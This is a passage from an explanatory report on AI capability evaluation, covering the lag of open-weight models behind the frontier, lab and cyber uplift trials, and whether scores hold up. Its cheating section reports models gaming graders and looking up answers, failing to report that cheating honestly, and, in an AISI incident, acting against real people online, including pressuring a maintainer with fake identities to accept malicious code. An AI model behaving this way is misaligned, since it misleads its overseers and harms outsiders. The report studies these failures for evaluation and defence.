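AISI reported a narrowing gap, but the claim that CAISI found a widening one seems mistaken. That claim appears in a forum headline, *Caisi states open models lag behind the American frontier, with the gap widening*, above a copy of CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation. The evaluation doesn't mention widening. CAISI wrote that the American frontier "tends to lead" the Chinese one by roughly eight months, which suggests a steady gap. CAISI's next overall figure, for GLM-5.2, was six months.

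The independent research group Epoch AI has found that the best open-weight models have fallen slightly further behind the frontier in overall capability. In October 2025, it put their average lag at three months, or about 7 points on its own index. For the period from January 2026, it put the lag at four months, or 8 points. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in cyber capability for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index. Mantell and Stewart reported that result in *The Epoch Brief* in October 2026.

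| Model | Tester | What the score covers | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five domains | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Four domains | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
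| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | Cyber | Not named | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | Overall | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI | Three new ranges | Claude Mythos 5 | 4–5 months |

Estimates of a single model's lag can differ by two or three months, as much as the narrowing that AISI reported. Comparing the lags of different models to find a trend is therefore unsound when the tests also differ. Comparing AISI's five months for DeepSeek V4 Pro with Epoch's later six to seven for GLM-5.3 would suggest that the gap was widening, while comparing CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro with Raschka's two for Kimi K3.1 Pro would suggest that it had nearly closed.

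Another difference is that CAISI measures how far Chinese models trail American ones, while AISI measures how far open models trail closed ones. For now the results are similar because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka puts Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. If an American company took the lead in open-weight models, the lag AISI measures could shrink while the lag CAISI measures stayed the same.

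It isn't clear whether open-weight models are further behind on cyber than on other tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro has a longer lag on cyber than overall, but CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was two months closer to the frontier on cyber. The Decoder suggests that open-weight models might lag on cyber because of limits on distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so its models' outputs would contain few examples of advanced hacking. This could explain the result for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it doesn't fit the one for GLM-5.2.

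Every estimate in the table puts the lag at under a year. For preparing defences, that rough agreement matters more than whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has based a forecast on it.

### Checking a government that tests its rivals

CAISI has a stake in the results. NIST describes it as a key part of efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". This interest could bias the results either way, because a long lag makes American companies look good, while a short one strengthens the case for controls on chip exports or open-weight models. CAISI's methods are a better guide than its interest to whether the comparison is fair.

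Several of CAISI's choices helped the Chinese models. It used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it. It compared DeepSeek V4 Pro's costs with those of the most competitive American model, and still found DeepSeek cheaper on most tests. It also reported that none of the public attacks it tried could hijack GLM-5.2 when working as an agent. For the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop any on which DeepSeek did well.

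Outsiders can check part of this work, because CAISI publishes its formula, scores, error margins and token budgets, and anyone with enough computing power can run the public benchmarks on GLM-5.2. The tests of American models are harder to repeat, because CAISI ran those models with the companies' external filters switched off. The downloaded Chinese models had no such filters either, so both groups were tested under similar conditions, but the public has to trust CAISI's figures for the frontier.

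The joint assessment of Kimi K3 estimates the model's overall cyber capability from ExploitBench alone, which makes the margin of error larger than for the other models. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the top American models averaged 76.2%, but the evaluators didn't name those models. In the report on GLM-5.2, published a week earlier, the three named American models scored between 38% and 57% on the same benchmark. Without the names and release dates of the stronger models, readers can't work out how many months behind Kimi K3 was.

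Other testers provide some reassurance. AISI and CAISI both matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6, even though AISI's narrow tasks differ from CAISI's cyber benchmarks. The two institutes work closely together, so evidence from outside government is also useful. The non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

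PortBench is harder to check because CAISI has to keep the tasks private so that developers can't train on them. But the test contributes to CAISI's lower estimates for both DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. If CAISI let an outside group rerun PortBench under a confidentiality agreement, that group could check the scores without exposing the tasks.

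## Uplift trials: whether people do better or faster with a model's help

Cyber and software tests measure what a model does alone. In laboratory work, a model can't handle cells or mix chemicals, so its effect depends on what people manage to do with its advice. Evaluators therefore measure its uplift in trials with people. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices spent eight weeks in a biology laboratory, about half of them with leading AI models and the rest with only the internet. Nine people completed the core set of tasks, four with models and five without.

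### Comparing people with and without a model

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model, and give both groups the same task and deadline. They then compare how many people finish, how good the work is and how long it takes. People who choose to use a model may already be more skilled or determined than people who don't. Random assignment tends to spread such differences evenly across the two groups, so if one group does much better, the model is probably the reason.

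The result also depends on what help the comparison group has. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government institutes, measures uplift against a "status quo" such as internet access. This is a harder baseline to beat than no help at all, because textbooks and videos already contain much of the information a model could give a novice.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with untrained staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, notes that the main barrier to doing biology experiments is often skill rather than knowledge. A test of a model's answers can't show whether a beginner will notice that a culture looks unhealthy or keep it free of contamination.

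### What AISI found in chemistry and biology

Most of the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) published results in biology and chemistry come from testing models without human users. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in each subject and gave them to people with PhDs or similar experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. By 2025 the best model had beaten the experts' biology score by about 60%, which means it scored roughly 61%. On questions about why an experiment had gone wrong, experts scored 44% in biology and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or about 83%. Models first outperformed experts on these troubleshooting questions in mid-2024, and a year later they did so on questions that included photographs of experiments.

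AISI's study of non-experts writing laboratory protocols comes closer to measuring uplift. It found that a model multiplied their odds of success by 4.7. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the success rate itself rose by a smaller factor. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would have been 0.25, and multiplying those by 4.7 would give a 54% success rate with the model. The confidence interval, from 2.8 to 7.9, would put that rate between 41% and 66%. AISI doesn't give the actual success rates alongside the ratio, so readers can't tell how many more people succeeded with the model.

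AISI also reports that novices with a model can succeed at hard tasks in a real laboratory, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It doesn't say how many would have succeeded without one. The link with heavier use is weak evidence that the model helped, because determined people may both use it more and work harder at the task.

RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a newer randomised trial that AISI commissioned, in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. The trial concerns attackers below expert level. AISI's cyber ranges provide little evidence about such attackers, because specialists set up the attacks in the ranges and then leave the model to work alone.

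### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the 153-person trial. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body. They could comment on the design but had no authority over it.

Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before an independent statistician assigned them to groups. They then had 39 sessions of four hours each, with goals but no instructions, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The researchers who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

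The model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The main outcome was completing three core tasks, which four of 77 people did in the model group (5.2%) and five of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the completion rate to about a quarter of the internet group's or raised it to more than two and a half times that rate.

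The interval is so wide because the tasks were harder than expected. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. At the completion rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It would very probably have detected an odds ratio as large as the 4.7 that AISI found for protocols, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 25%. The comparison is loose because the tasks and participants differed, but it suggests models helped people much more with writing a plan than with carrying it out.

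There were signs of a smaller benefit. In the model group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they added later, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked, but anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so these aren't 21 separate pieces of evidence.

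Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone do a procedure teaches more than reading about it. In one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Unlike in AISI's studies, people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

When this trial began, leading models had been outperforming experts on AISI's troubleshooting tests for about a year. Yet novices with access to such models did not complete significantly more of the work than novices without them. A model's high score on laboratory questions is therefore poor evidence that a beginner could do the experiment with its help. The models used in the trial are now old. Participants started with Anthropic's Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 only in the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a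 worst-case estimate of the risk from frontier models.

### When the average time goes the wrong way

Time saved is hard to measure because some participants never finish. If a model helps weaker participants finish when they otherwise wouldn't have, their slow times enter the average completion time, and it can rise even though the model helped everyone.

Suppose six people have ten hours to complete a task. The table shows how each would do without a model and with one. In a real trial, researchers could observe only one of the two columns for each person, so they would need two groups.

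| Participant | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| 2 | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| 3 | 6 hours | 5 hours |
| 4 | Unfinished | 7 hours |
| 5 | Unfinished | 8 hours |
| 6 | Unfinished | 9 hours |
| Average of those who finish | 5 hours | 6 hours |
| Average with unfinished attempts counted as 10 hours | 7.5 hours | 6 hours |

Comparing only the people who finish makes the model appear to slow the work by 20%, because it sets the three strongest people without the model against all six with it. Counting each unfinished attempt as the full ten hours keeps everyone in the comparison and gives a saving of 1.5 hours. Statisticians call an average calculated this way the restricted mean time. It understates the benefit here, since participants 4 to 6 would have needed more than ten hours without the model. If they had needed 15, 16 and 20 hours, the true average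 without the model would be 11 hours and the saving would be five.

Researchers can also plot the share of people who have finished over time. After five hours, two of the six have finished without the model and three with it. After nine hours, three have finished without it and six with it. The curve shows both how many people finish and how soon, which a single average cannot show.

Hong and colleagues used both methods and counted dropouts as not completing the tasks. The model group's restricted mean time to success at growing cells was about six days shorter. The difference arises because more people in the model group succeeded, and perhaps also because some succeeded sooner.

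The same problem affects the human times behind time horizons, because METR averages only successful attempts. In the forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) finds that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28–47%. The doubling times change by less than 10%, because the error affects old and new models similarly.

Counting unfinished attempts can't correct for tasks that people never start. In a 2026 trial, METR asked software developers to propose tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had not proposed some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Other developers refused to take part, and one participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

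METR's earlier trial, with tools from early 2025, found that AI made tasks take 19% longer. In the new trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers returning from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because the tasks and people missing from the trial were the ones likely to gain most, but it considers the data too unreliable to say how much larger. Some developers also said that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, so even an accurate measure of time wouldn't have captured the whole effect.

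### What a trial has to define, control and report

NIST's draft guidance on these studies, SP 2400-801, is open for comment and may change. NIST announced it on 24 November in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI stands for super intelligence. According to Executive Gov, NIST's earlier draft on automated benchmarks described them as less effective for evaluations that involve people.

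Outside government, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) proposed 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. They start from an established framework with four questions about any experiment: whether the difference could be due to chance, whether the treatment caused it, whether the outcome measures what the researchers care about, and whether the result holds elsewhere. They add a fifth principle, that other people should be able to check and repeat the work.

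Before the laboratory trial began, Hong and colleagues had to define who counted as a novice and what counted as success. They registered the trial in advance, and they registered the analysis plan before they knew who was in which group. This made it harder to pick a flattering outcome afterwards. They lowered the threshold for one task after the study ended but before they saw the groups' results, and they reported the change.

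They also had to keep the internet group from using AI, so they blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. Four of the 76 people still reported using AI occasionally, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. This control will become harder to maintain as more websites build in AI, and less realistic as fewer people normally use the internet without it.

Whether the outcome measures the right thing is harder to settle. The trial supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, which made it easier than real life in some ways, so it can't show whether a novice could organise a whole project. But participants couldn't ask another person for help or study outside the sessions, which made other parts of the work harder.

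### Trials take months and models change in weeks

A trial's results can be out of date by the time they are published. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026. RAND's trial finished in January 2026, three months before AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a company network. Much of the delay in biology is unavoidable because experiments have to wait for cells to grow.

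How much this matters depends on the result. If a trial finds that an old model helped novices substantially, newer models will probably help at least as much, unless their safeguards are stronger, so the finding stays useful as a minimum. A finding of little or no benefit quickly becomes less useful because the next model may help people past whatever held them back. Better advice on materials, for example, could have removed one of the obstacles in the 2025 trial. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* therefore calls the result a "snapshot" and argues for repeated measurement in real laboratories.

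Shorter trials are possible for some kinds of work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains AI models. Each person was randomly assigned to use either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, so it worked about 1.8 times as fast.

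This design avoids several of the earlier problems. Nobody has to work without AI, so people have less reason to refuse to take part, and they can't hold back tasks because METR chooses the task. Researchers can also compare the quality of everyone's work at each hour without waiting for anyone to finish. But the pilot measures how much more a new model helps than an old one, and doesn't show how either compares with no model. It also covers only one software task.

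Biology trials can't use the eight-hour format, but they could make the same comparison by giving one group the model from the last trial and another group the newest one. Automated tests are still the only practical way to check every release. But models were already outscoring experts on those tests when novices were getting little measurable benefit from using them, so evaluators also need an occasional laboratory trial to show what a given score means for real users. The 2025 trial shows this for models like Opus 4 and o3, but it is weak evidence about what a novice could do with the models of December 2026.

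## Cheating, contaminated tests and repeat testing: whether the scores hold up

A test score can mislead even when the grading software works as intended. The model may have found the answer online, or satisfied the grader without doing the task. A team that repeats the test with slightly different settings may also get a different score. In late 2025 CAISI searched the records of its past tests and found that models had passed some tasks by cheating, in well under 1% of runs on two benchmarks and almost 5% on a third. AISI later found that every model it examined had tried to cheat. Cheating at the rates CAISI found would rarely change a conclusion, but it can distort the results of small tests. Outsiders can seldom check for it because the institutes keep many tasks and records private.

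### Looked-up answers and fooled graders

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman of CAISI, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what evaluators want a task to measure and how they built it. CAISI found two kinds. In solution contamination, the model finds information that reveals the solution. In grader gaming, the model scores well without doing the intended task.

CAISI found examples on three benchmarks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag puzzles from past hacking competitions, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real faults in open-source software. In CVE-Bench, a model has to exploit a particular known flaw and prove it by causing a specified effect on a server, such as making it stop responding.

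| Benchmark | What the models did | Kind | Runs passed this way, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found flags or walkthroughs online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read newer versions of the code, with the fault fixed | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the grader's checks without properly fixing the fault | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version | Crashed the server without using the flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

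These percentages pool several models, so the effect on one model's score can be larger. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI traced all the grader gaming to OpenAI's o4-mini, which passed 5 of 498 tasks that way. Counting those runs as failures would lower its score by one percentage point, about half the standard error on a test of that size. CVE-Bench scores are more easily distorted because CAISI's results cover only 15 tasks, each worth 6.7 points, and several models found loopholes in the same tasks. A model that always used a loophole in three of them would gain 20 points without exploiting the intended flaw in any of the three.

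Solution contamination occurs when a model finds a benchmark's solution during the test, rather than learning it in training, so it can happen even if the benchmark is newer than the model. It can also happen without internet access, as CAISI learned when models found a Cybench flag accidentally left in a configuration file.

Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. CAISI searched the Cybench records of 14 models for guesswork and found that all of them had tried to guess a flag at least once, but none had succeeded. Only o3 and GPT-5, which CAISI describes as newer and more capable, had passed Cybench tasks by finding the answers online.

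### How reviewers find it

Reading every record by hand would take too long, so CAISI has language models review them first. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the first reviewer models flagged too much, such as every internet search. People then checked the flagged cases and tightened the criteria. The models became more reliable once CAISI gave them the intended solution to each task and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating. The final system combines the results from several reviewer models. People confirmed each successful case that CAISI reports, but the models may have missed others, so the percentages are minimums.

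The search also showed that CAISI's instructions were partly to blame. CAISI had never told models not to look up Cybench flags. On CVE-Bench, it had banned looking up any further information about the flaw, even though it considered downloading the software's source code reasonable. CAISI has since rewritten the rules and now runs coding tests offline. In cyber tests, models can install software packages and visit approved sites. A CVE-Bench run that crashes the server without using the named flaw now counts as a failure.

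UK AISI's own analysis, published in July 2026, covers five models, which CyberScoop lists as GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. That figure isn't comparable with CAISI's, because AISI counts attempts whether or not they work. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* finds no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tries to cheat, and suggests that how developers train a model matters more.

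Evaluators can't reliably detect cheating by asking the model afterwards. The models in AISI's study didn't consistently report what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI therefore has people read the records before it publishes a capability result, but this takes time, which evaluators often lack before a release. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in the results it reports. It also says that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

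### When a test reached real people

A week after that analysis, AISI found a more serious problem. It had been comparing a new cyber range with an existing one in 122 runs with seven models. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, models acted against real people and organisations on the open internet in ten of those runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI counted 19 such actions and found no evidence of real-world harm.

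AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools, so they had not broken out of their test environment. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters and hadn't told the models to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible within the rules, although models sometimes behaved this way even with correct instructions. The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, when general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. AISI then stopped all the runs within about an hour.

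A model can also get internet access by accident during a test. Anthropic reports four incidents in cyber evaluations built by an outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

AISI concluded that the test environment has to prevent harm even if the model tries to go beyond its task. It is adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. NIST has since published practices for handling incidents in training and evaluation. The problem affects more than one developer's models. In September, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this type in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

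The incident also makes the models harder to compare, because some runs influenced others. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went out of bounds, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. The usual confidence intervals assume that runs are independent, so they would overstate the evidence that the models differ.

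It is also unclear how to score a run that reaches its goal by leaving the permitted area. Suppose a model succeeds in six of ten runs but leaves the permitted area in two of those six. Its success rate is 60% if all six count, 40% if the two count as failures, and 50% if the evaluators discard them. CAISI suggests discarding such runs when they are rare and automatically counting them as failures when they are common. Counting them as failures is stricter, because the model might otherwise have found a legitimate route.

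Neither choice is quite right for judging danger. A criminal wouldn't care about the test's boundaries, so an out-of-bounds success can be evidence of a dangerous ability, though not the one the test was built to measure. It would be better to publish the three counts separately (four clean successes, two out of bounds, four failures) and let readers choose how to score them. Zero Energy's misconfigured router is a different case, because the error was inside the simulated network and the models were free to use any route through it.

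### Nine teams and two anonymous models

Even without cheating, a score is of limited use if another team can't reproduce it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has run three joint exercises to find out what makes results differ. In the first, in late 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks and recorded the settings they chose. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* explains that the teams wanted to learn about the process of joint testing, not to produce new scores, so they used the benchmarks despite knowing that two were probably saturated. One lesson was that minor differences in method can affect the results, according to TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*.

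The second exercise compared models across languages. Singapore AISI's *Improving methodologies for AI model evaluations across global languages* reports that human graders still had to use their own judgement, even with detailed guides and criteria they had discussed at length.

The third exercise, reported in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), is the most informative about the effects of test settings. Institutes or government offices from eight countries and the European Commission took part, but the United States did not. In the cyber part, the British, Australian and EU teams tested two open models, labelled E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 easier capture-the-flag tasks. The teams started from the same set-up, with ten runs per task and 2.5 million tokens per run, and then each changed different settings.

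| Setting | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E did worse at high values, F hardly changed |
| Token budget | 2.5 million to 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Instructions | Two alternative versions | No significant effect |
| Tools | Python or command-line tool removed | No significant effect on success, but much higher token use |
| Runs per task | 5 to 10 | Little further gain in precision |

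The choice of benchmark affected the scores far more than any of these. With the standard instructions, Model E passed about 68% of runs on Intercode and 11% on Cybench. Model F passed about 57% and 8%.

Temperature controls how random a model's choice of each next token is. Seah and colleagues think Model F was less sensitive to it because two other settings limited F to its most likely tokens. At each step, F chose from no more than 64 tokens, while E had no such limit. If a report gives the temperature but leaves out these settings, another team may not be able to reproduce the result.

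The exercise also shows why outsiders need the detailed results. In the analysis, model E got worse at high temperatures, but the report's key findings attribute this to F. The summary on UK AISI's website, *International joint testing exercise*, repeats the swapped names.

Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench runs, but doubling the budget barely helped because it spent most of the extra tokens on approaches that led nowhere. This result doesn't carry over to newer models, which make much better use of long runs. Faults in the test environment, such as missing or incorrect files, may have lowered the scores more than the token limit did. The models ran into these faults on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, though there were still other ways to solve those tasks.

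Another part of the exercise tested how well language models can grade other models. Two judge models decided whether agents had behaved safely in tasks involving fraud or private information. They disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time, and in most languages they were more lenient than the reviewers. If a judge makes 23 mistakes in 100 cases, 17 too lenient and 6 too strict, the pass rate comes out 11 points too high. If the mistakes balanced, the pass rate would be right even though almost a quarter of the verdicts were wrong, so checking only the pass rate can miss a bad judge.

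None of this measures how much two institutes' results would differ if they followed the same instructions independently. In the cyber part of the third exercise, the teams changed different settings and used CAISI's version of Cybench, so they would have shared any errors in its code. AISI and CAISI's first joint test of a model, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, consisted of "separate but complementary tests", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). Separate tests cover more ground but don't show whether either institute would get the same result if it repeated the other's test. The closest public comparison may be the two official scores for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, which differ by about as much as one of the benchmark's 41 flaws is worth.

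### What NIST's guidance asks for

NIST has written two documents on benchmark testing. NIST AI 800-2, a draft, covers how to choose, run and report automated benchmarks. NIST AI 800-3 covers statistics and argues that evaluators should state which statistical model they use to analyse their results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) builds on NIST AI 800-2 and gives more specific advice to outside evaluators.

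Much of that advice is about keeping tuning separate from scoring. Evaluators often have to try several prompts and settings to get the best out of a model. The network advises them to do this on one set of tasks and calculate the published score on another they haven't looked at. It suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and the rest for the final score, and calls tuning on the final set one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

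Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompts on the same 100 questions and publishes only the best score. The model's true success rate is 50% with every prompt, so each score has a standard error of five points. If the ten scores vary independently, the best will be about 58% on average, which overstates the model's success rate by about eight points through luck alone.

The network also warns that the same model can perform differently depending on who runs it. A provider may store the model's parameters at lower precision to save money, or limit how much text the model can read at once. Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, for example because of how the provider groups requests. The network recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large gap.

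ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's AI safety institute, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. The interval describes how the model would do on similar questions, not just on the 100 it answered. A second model that scored 87 would have an overlapping interval, so it might not actually be better.

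Two models' intervals can overlap even when the gap between their scores is unlikely to be due to chance. If the models scored 830 and 870 out of 1,000, their intervals would overlap slightly, at around 85%, but equally good models would show a gap that large only about 1% of the time. An interval for the difference itself is a better test. When both models answer the same questions, evaluators can also compare them question by question, which usually gives a more precise result. The precision depends on the method, which is one reason to state the statistical model used to calculate an interval, as NIST recommends.

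### Secret answers and outside checks

Publishing a test lets other people find its mistakes, but the answers can then get into the training data of later models. A model trained on them may score well without having the ability being tested. Some tasks are also dangerous to publish because they contain instructions for weapons or cyber attacks. ISED wants evaluators to be as open as possible by default, but concludes that they have to withhold a large proportion of their questions to reduce contamination substantially. Developers can use even a published sample to generate similar questions for training.

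Publishing full records of test runs also has benefits, because they can reveal problems that final scores don't show. SWE-bench's public site hosts the full records of many runs. When people discovered that models could find future fixes in the code's history, they used those records to check how much this had affected the leaderboard. CAISI learned from records posted by other evaluators that they were running SWE-bench Verified without the internet access it allowed in its own runs.

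As a compromise, evaluators can publish some tasks and hold back the rest. If they split a benchmark at random, the two parts should be equally hard, so a much higher score on the public part suggests contamination. Suppose a model gets 80% on 200 public questions and 65% on 200 private ones. The 15-point gap is more than three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Comparing the two parts is a better test than comparing two different benchmarks, such as PortBench and SWE-bench Verified, because the two parts measure the same skills.

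Evaluators can also share different amounts of detail with different audiences. ISED proposes giving the public less, trusted bodies such as other governments' institutes more, and the developer the full findings, which it needs to fix the model. CAISI suggests that evaluators who have to keep tasks secret publish the settings and explain how reviewers looked for cheating. Readers can then judge the method, but they still have to trust that the evaluator followed it correctly. A second institute with access to the private tasks could check this, which seems a better use of joint testing than running different tests side by side.

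### FrontierCyber and AgentCyberRange

Irregular avoids part of the contamination problem by testing models on real software and devices in which nobody has planted a flaw. Its FrontierCyber benchmark has 226 challenges, some of which require a model to find a vulnerability that nobody has reported, so the model can't have learned the answer in training and can't look it up. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the challenges are a fair sample of similar ones, the 95% intervals are about 32–44% and 11–20%, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

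| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty levels are less convincing than the totals. Sol did about equally well on easy, medium and hard challenges, and Astra did better on hard ones than on medium ones. Irregular's predictions of difficulty match these models' results only at the top level, so a "hard" rating is not a measurement of skill.

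Astra also did better than Sol in AISI's test on Zero Energy, but the size of the gain depends on the test. Sol never succeeded on that single network and Astra always did, while the success rate across a broad collection of targets rose from 15% to 38%. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of longer attacks, the average rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra.

Outsiders can't repeat the FrontierCyber test because Irregular withholds the technical details, as some of the flaws may still exist in systems that people use. A challenge changes once the manufacturer fixes the flaw, so a fair comparison requires testing both models on the same version of the benchmark, as Irregular did. Irregular worked with OpenAI, which gives it good access but makes the test less independent than one run by a group with no connection to the company.

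Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, took the opposite approach in *AGENTCYBERRANGE* and published their tasks, software and complete dataset. The collection has 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications and eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, some with active defences or decoys. The team gave six AI systems the same prompts and budgets and ran each three times.

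GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex scaffold did best, succeeding at 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the tasks that start from a foothold inside a network. More specific hints raised those figures to 33.0% and 46.3%, so part of the difficulty was finding where to attack. Results also varied between repeat runs, and the systems often set off decoys or left warning signs for defenders. The same model had completed AISI's The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. The tests differ too much for the similar percentages to confirm each other, but in both, the model sometimes carried an attack through a network and often failed.

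Anyone with enough computing power can check the Fudan result, but not AISI's. However, later models may have trained on Fudan's published tasks, so a high score in 2027 would be harder to interpret than GPT-5.5's score is now. Governments need open tests so that outsiders can check the method, and private tests to check whether a high score on the open ones reflects real ability.

### What a report has to state

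For others to check a score, the report should give at least:

- the exact model and checkpoint, who ran it, and which safeguards were on;
- the number and type of tasks, whether they are public, and how many the evaluators held back;
- the instructions, scaffold, tools, internet access, temperature and related settings, and token budget;
- the number of runs per task, how the evaluators combined them, the confidence interval, and any runs they left out and why;
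- how they graded the runs and how often the grader agreed with people;
- how they looked for cheating, how much they found, and how they counted those runs;
- any connection between the evaluators and the developer.

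## UK financial regulators: from test scores to a judgement about a sector

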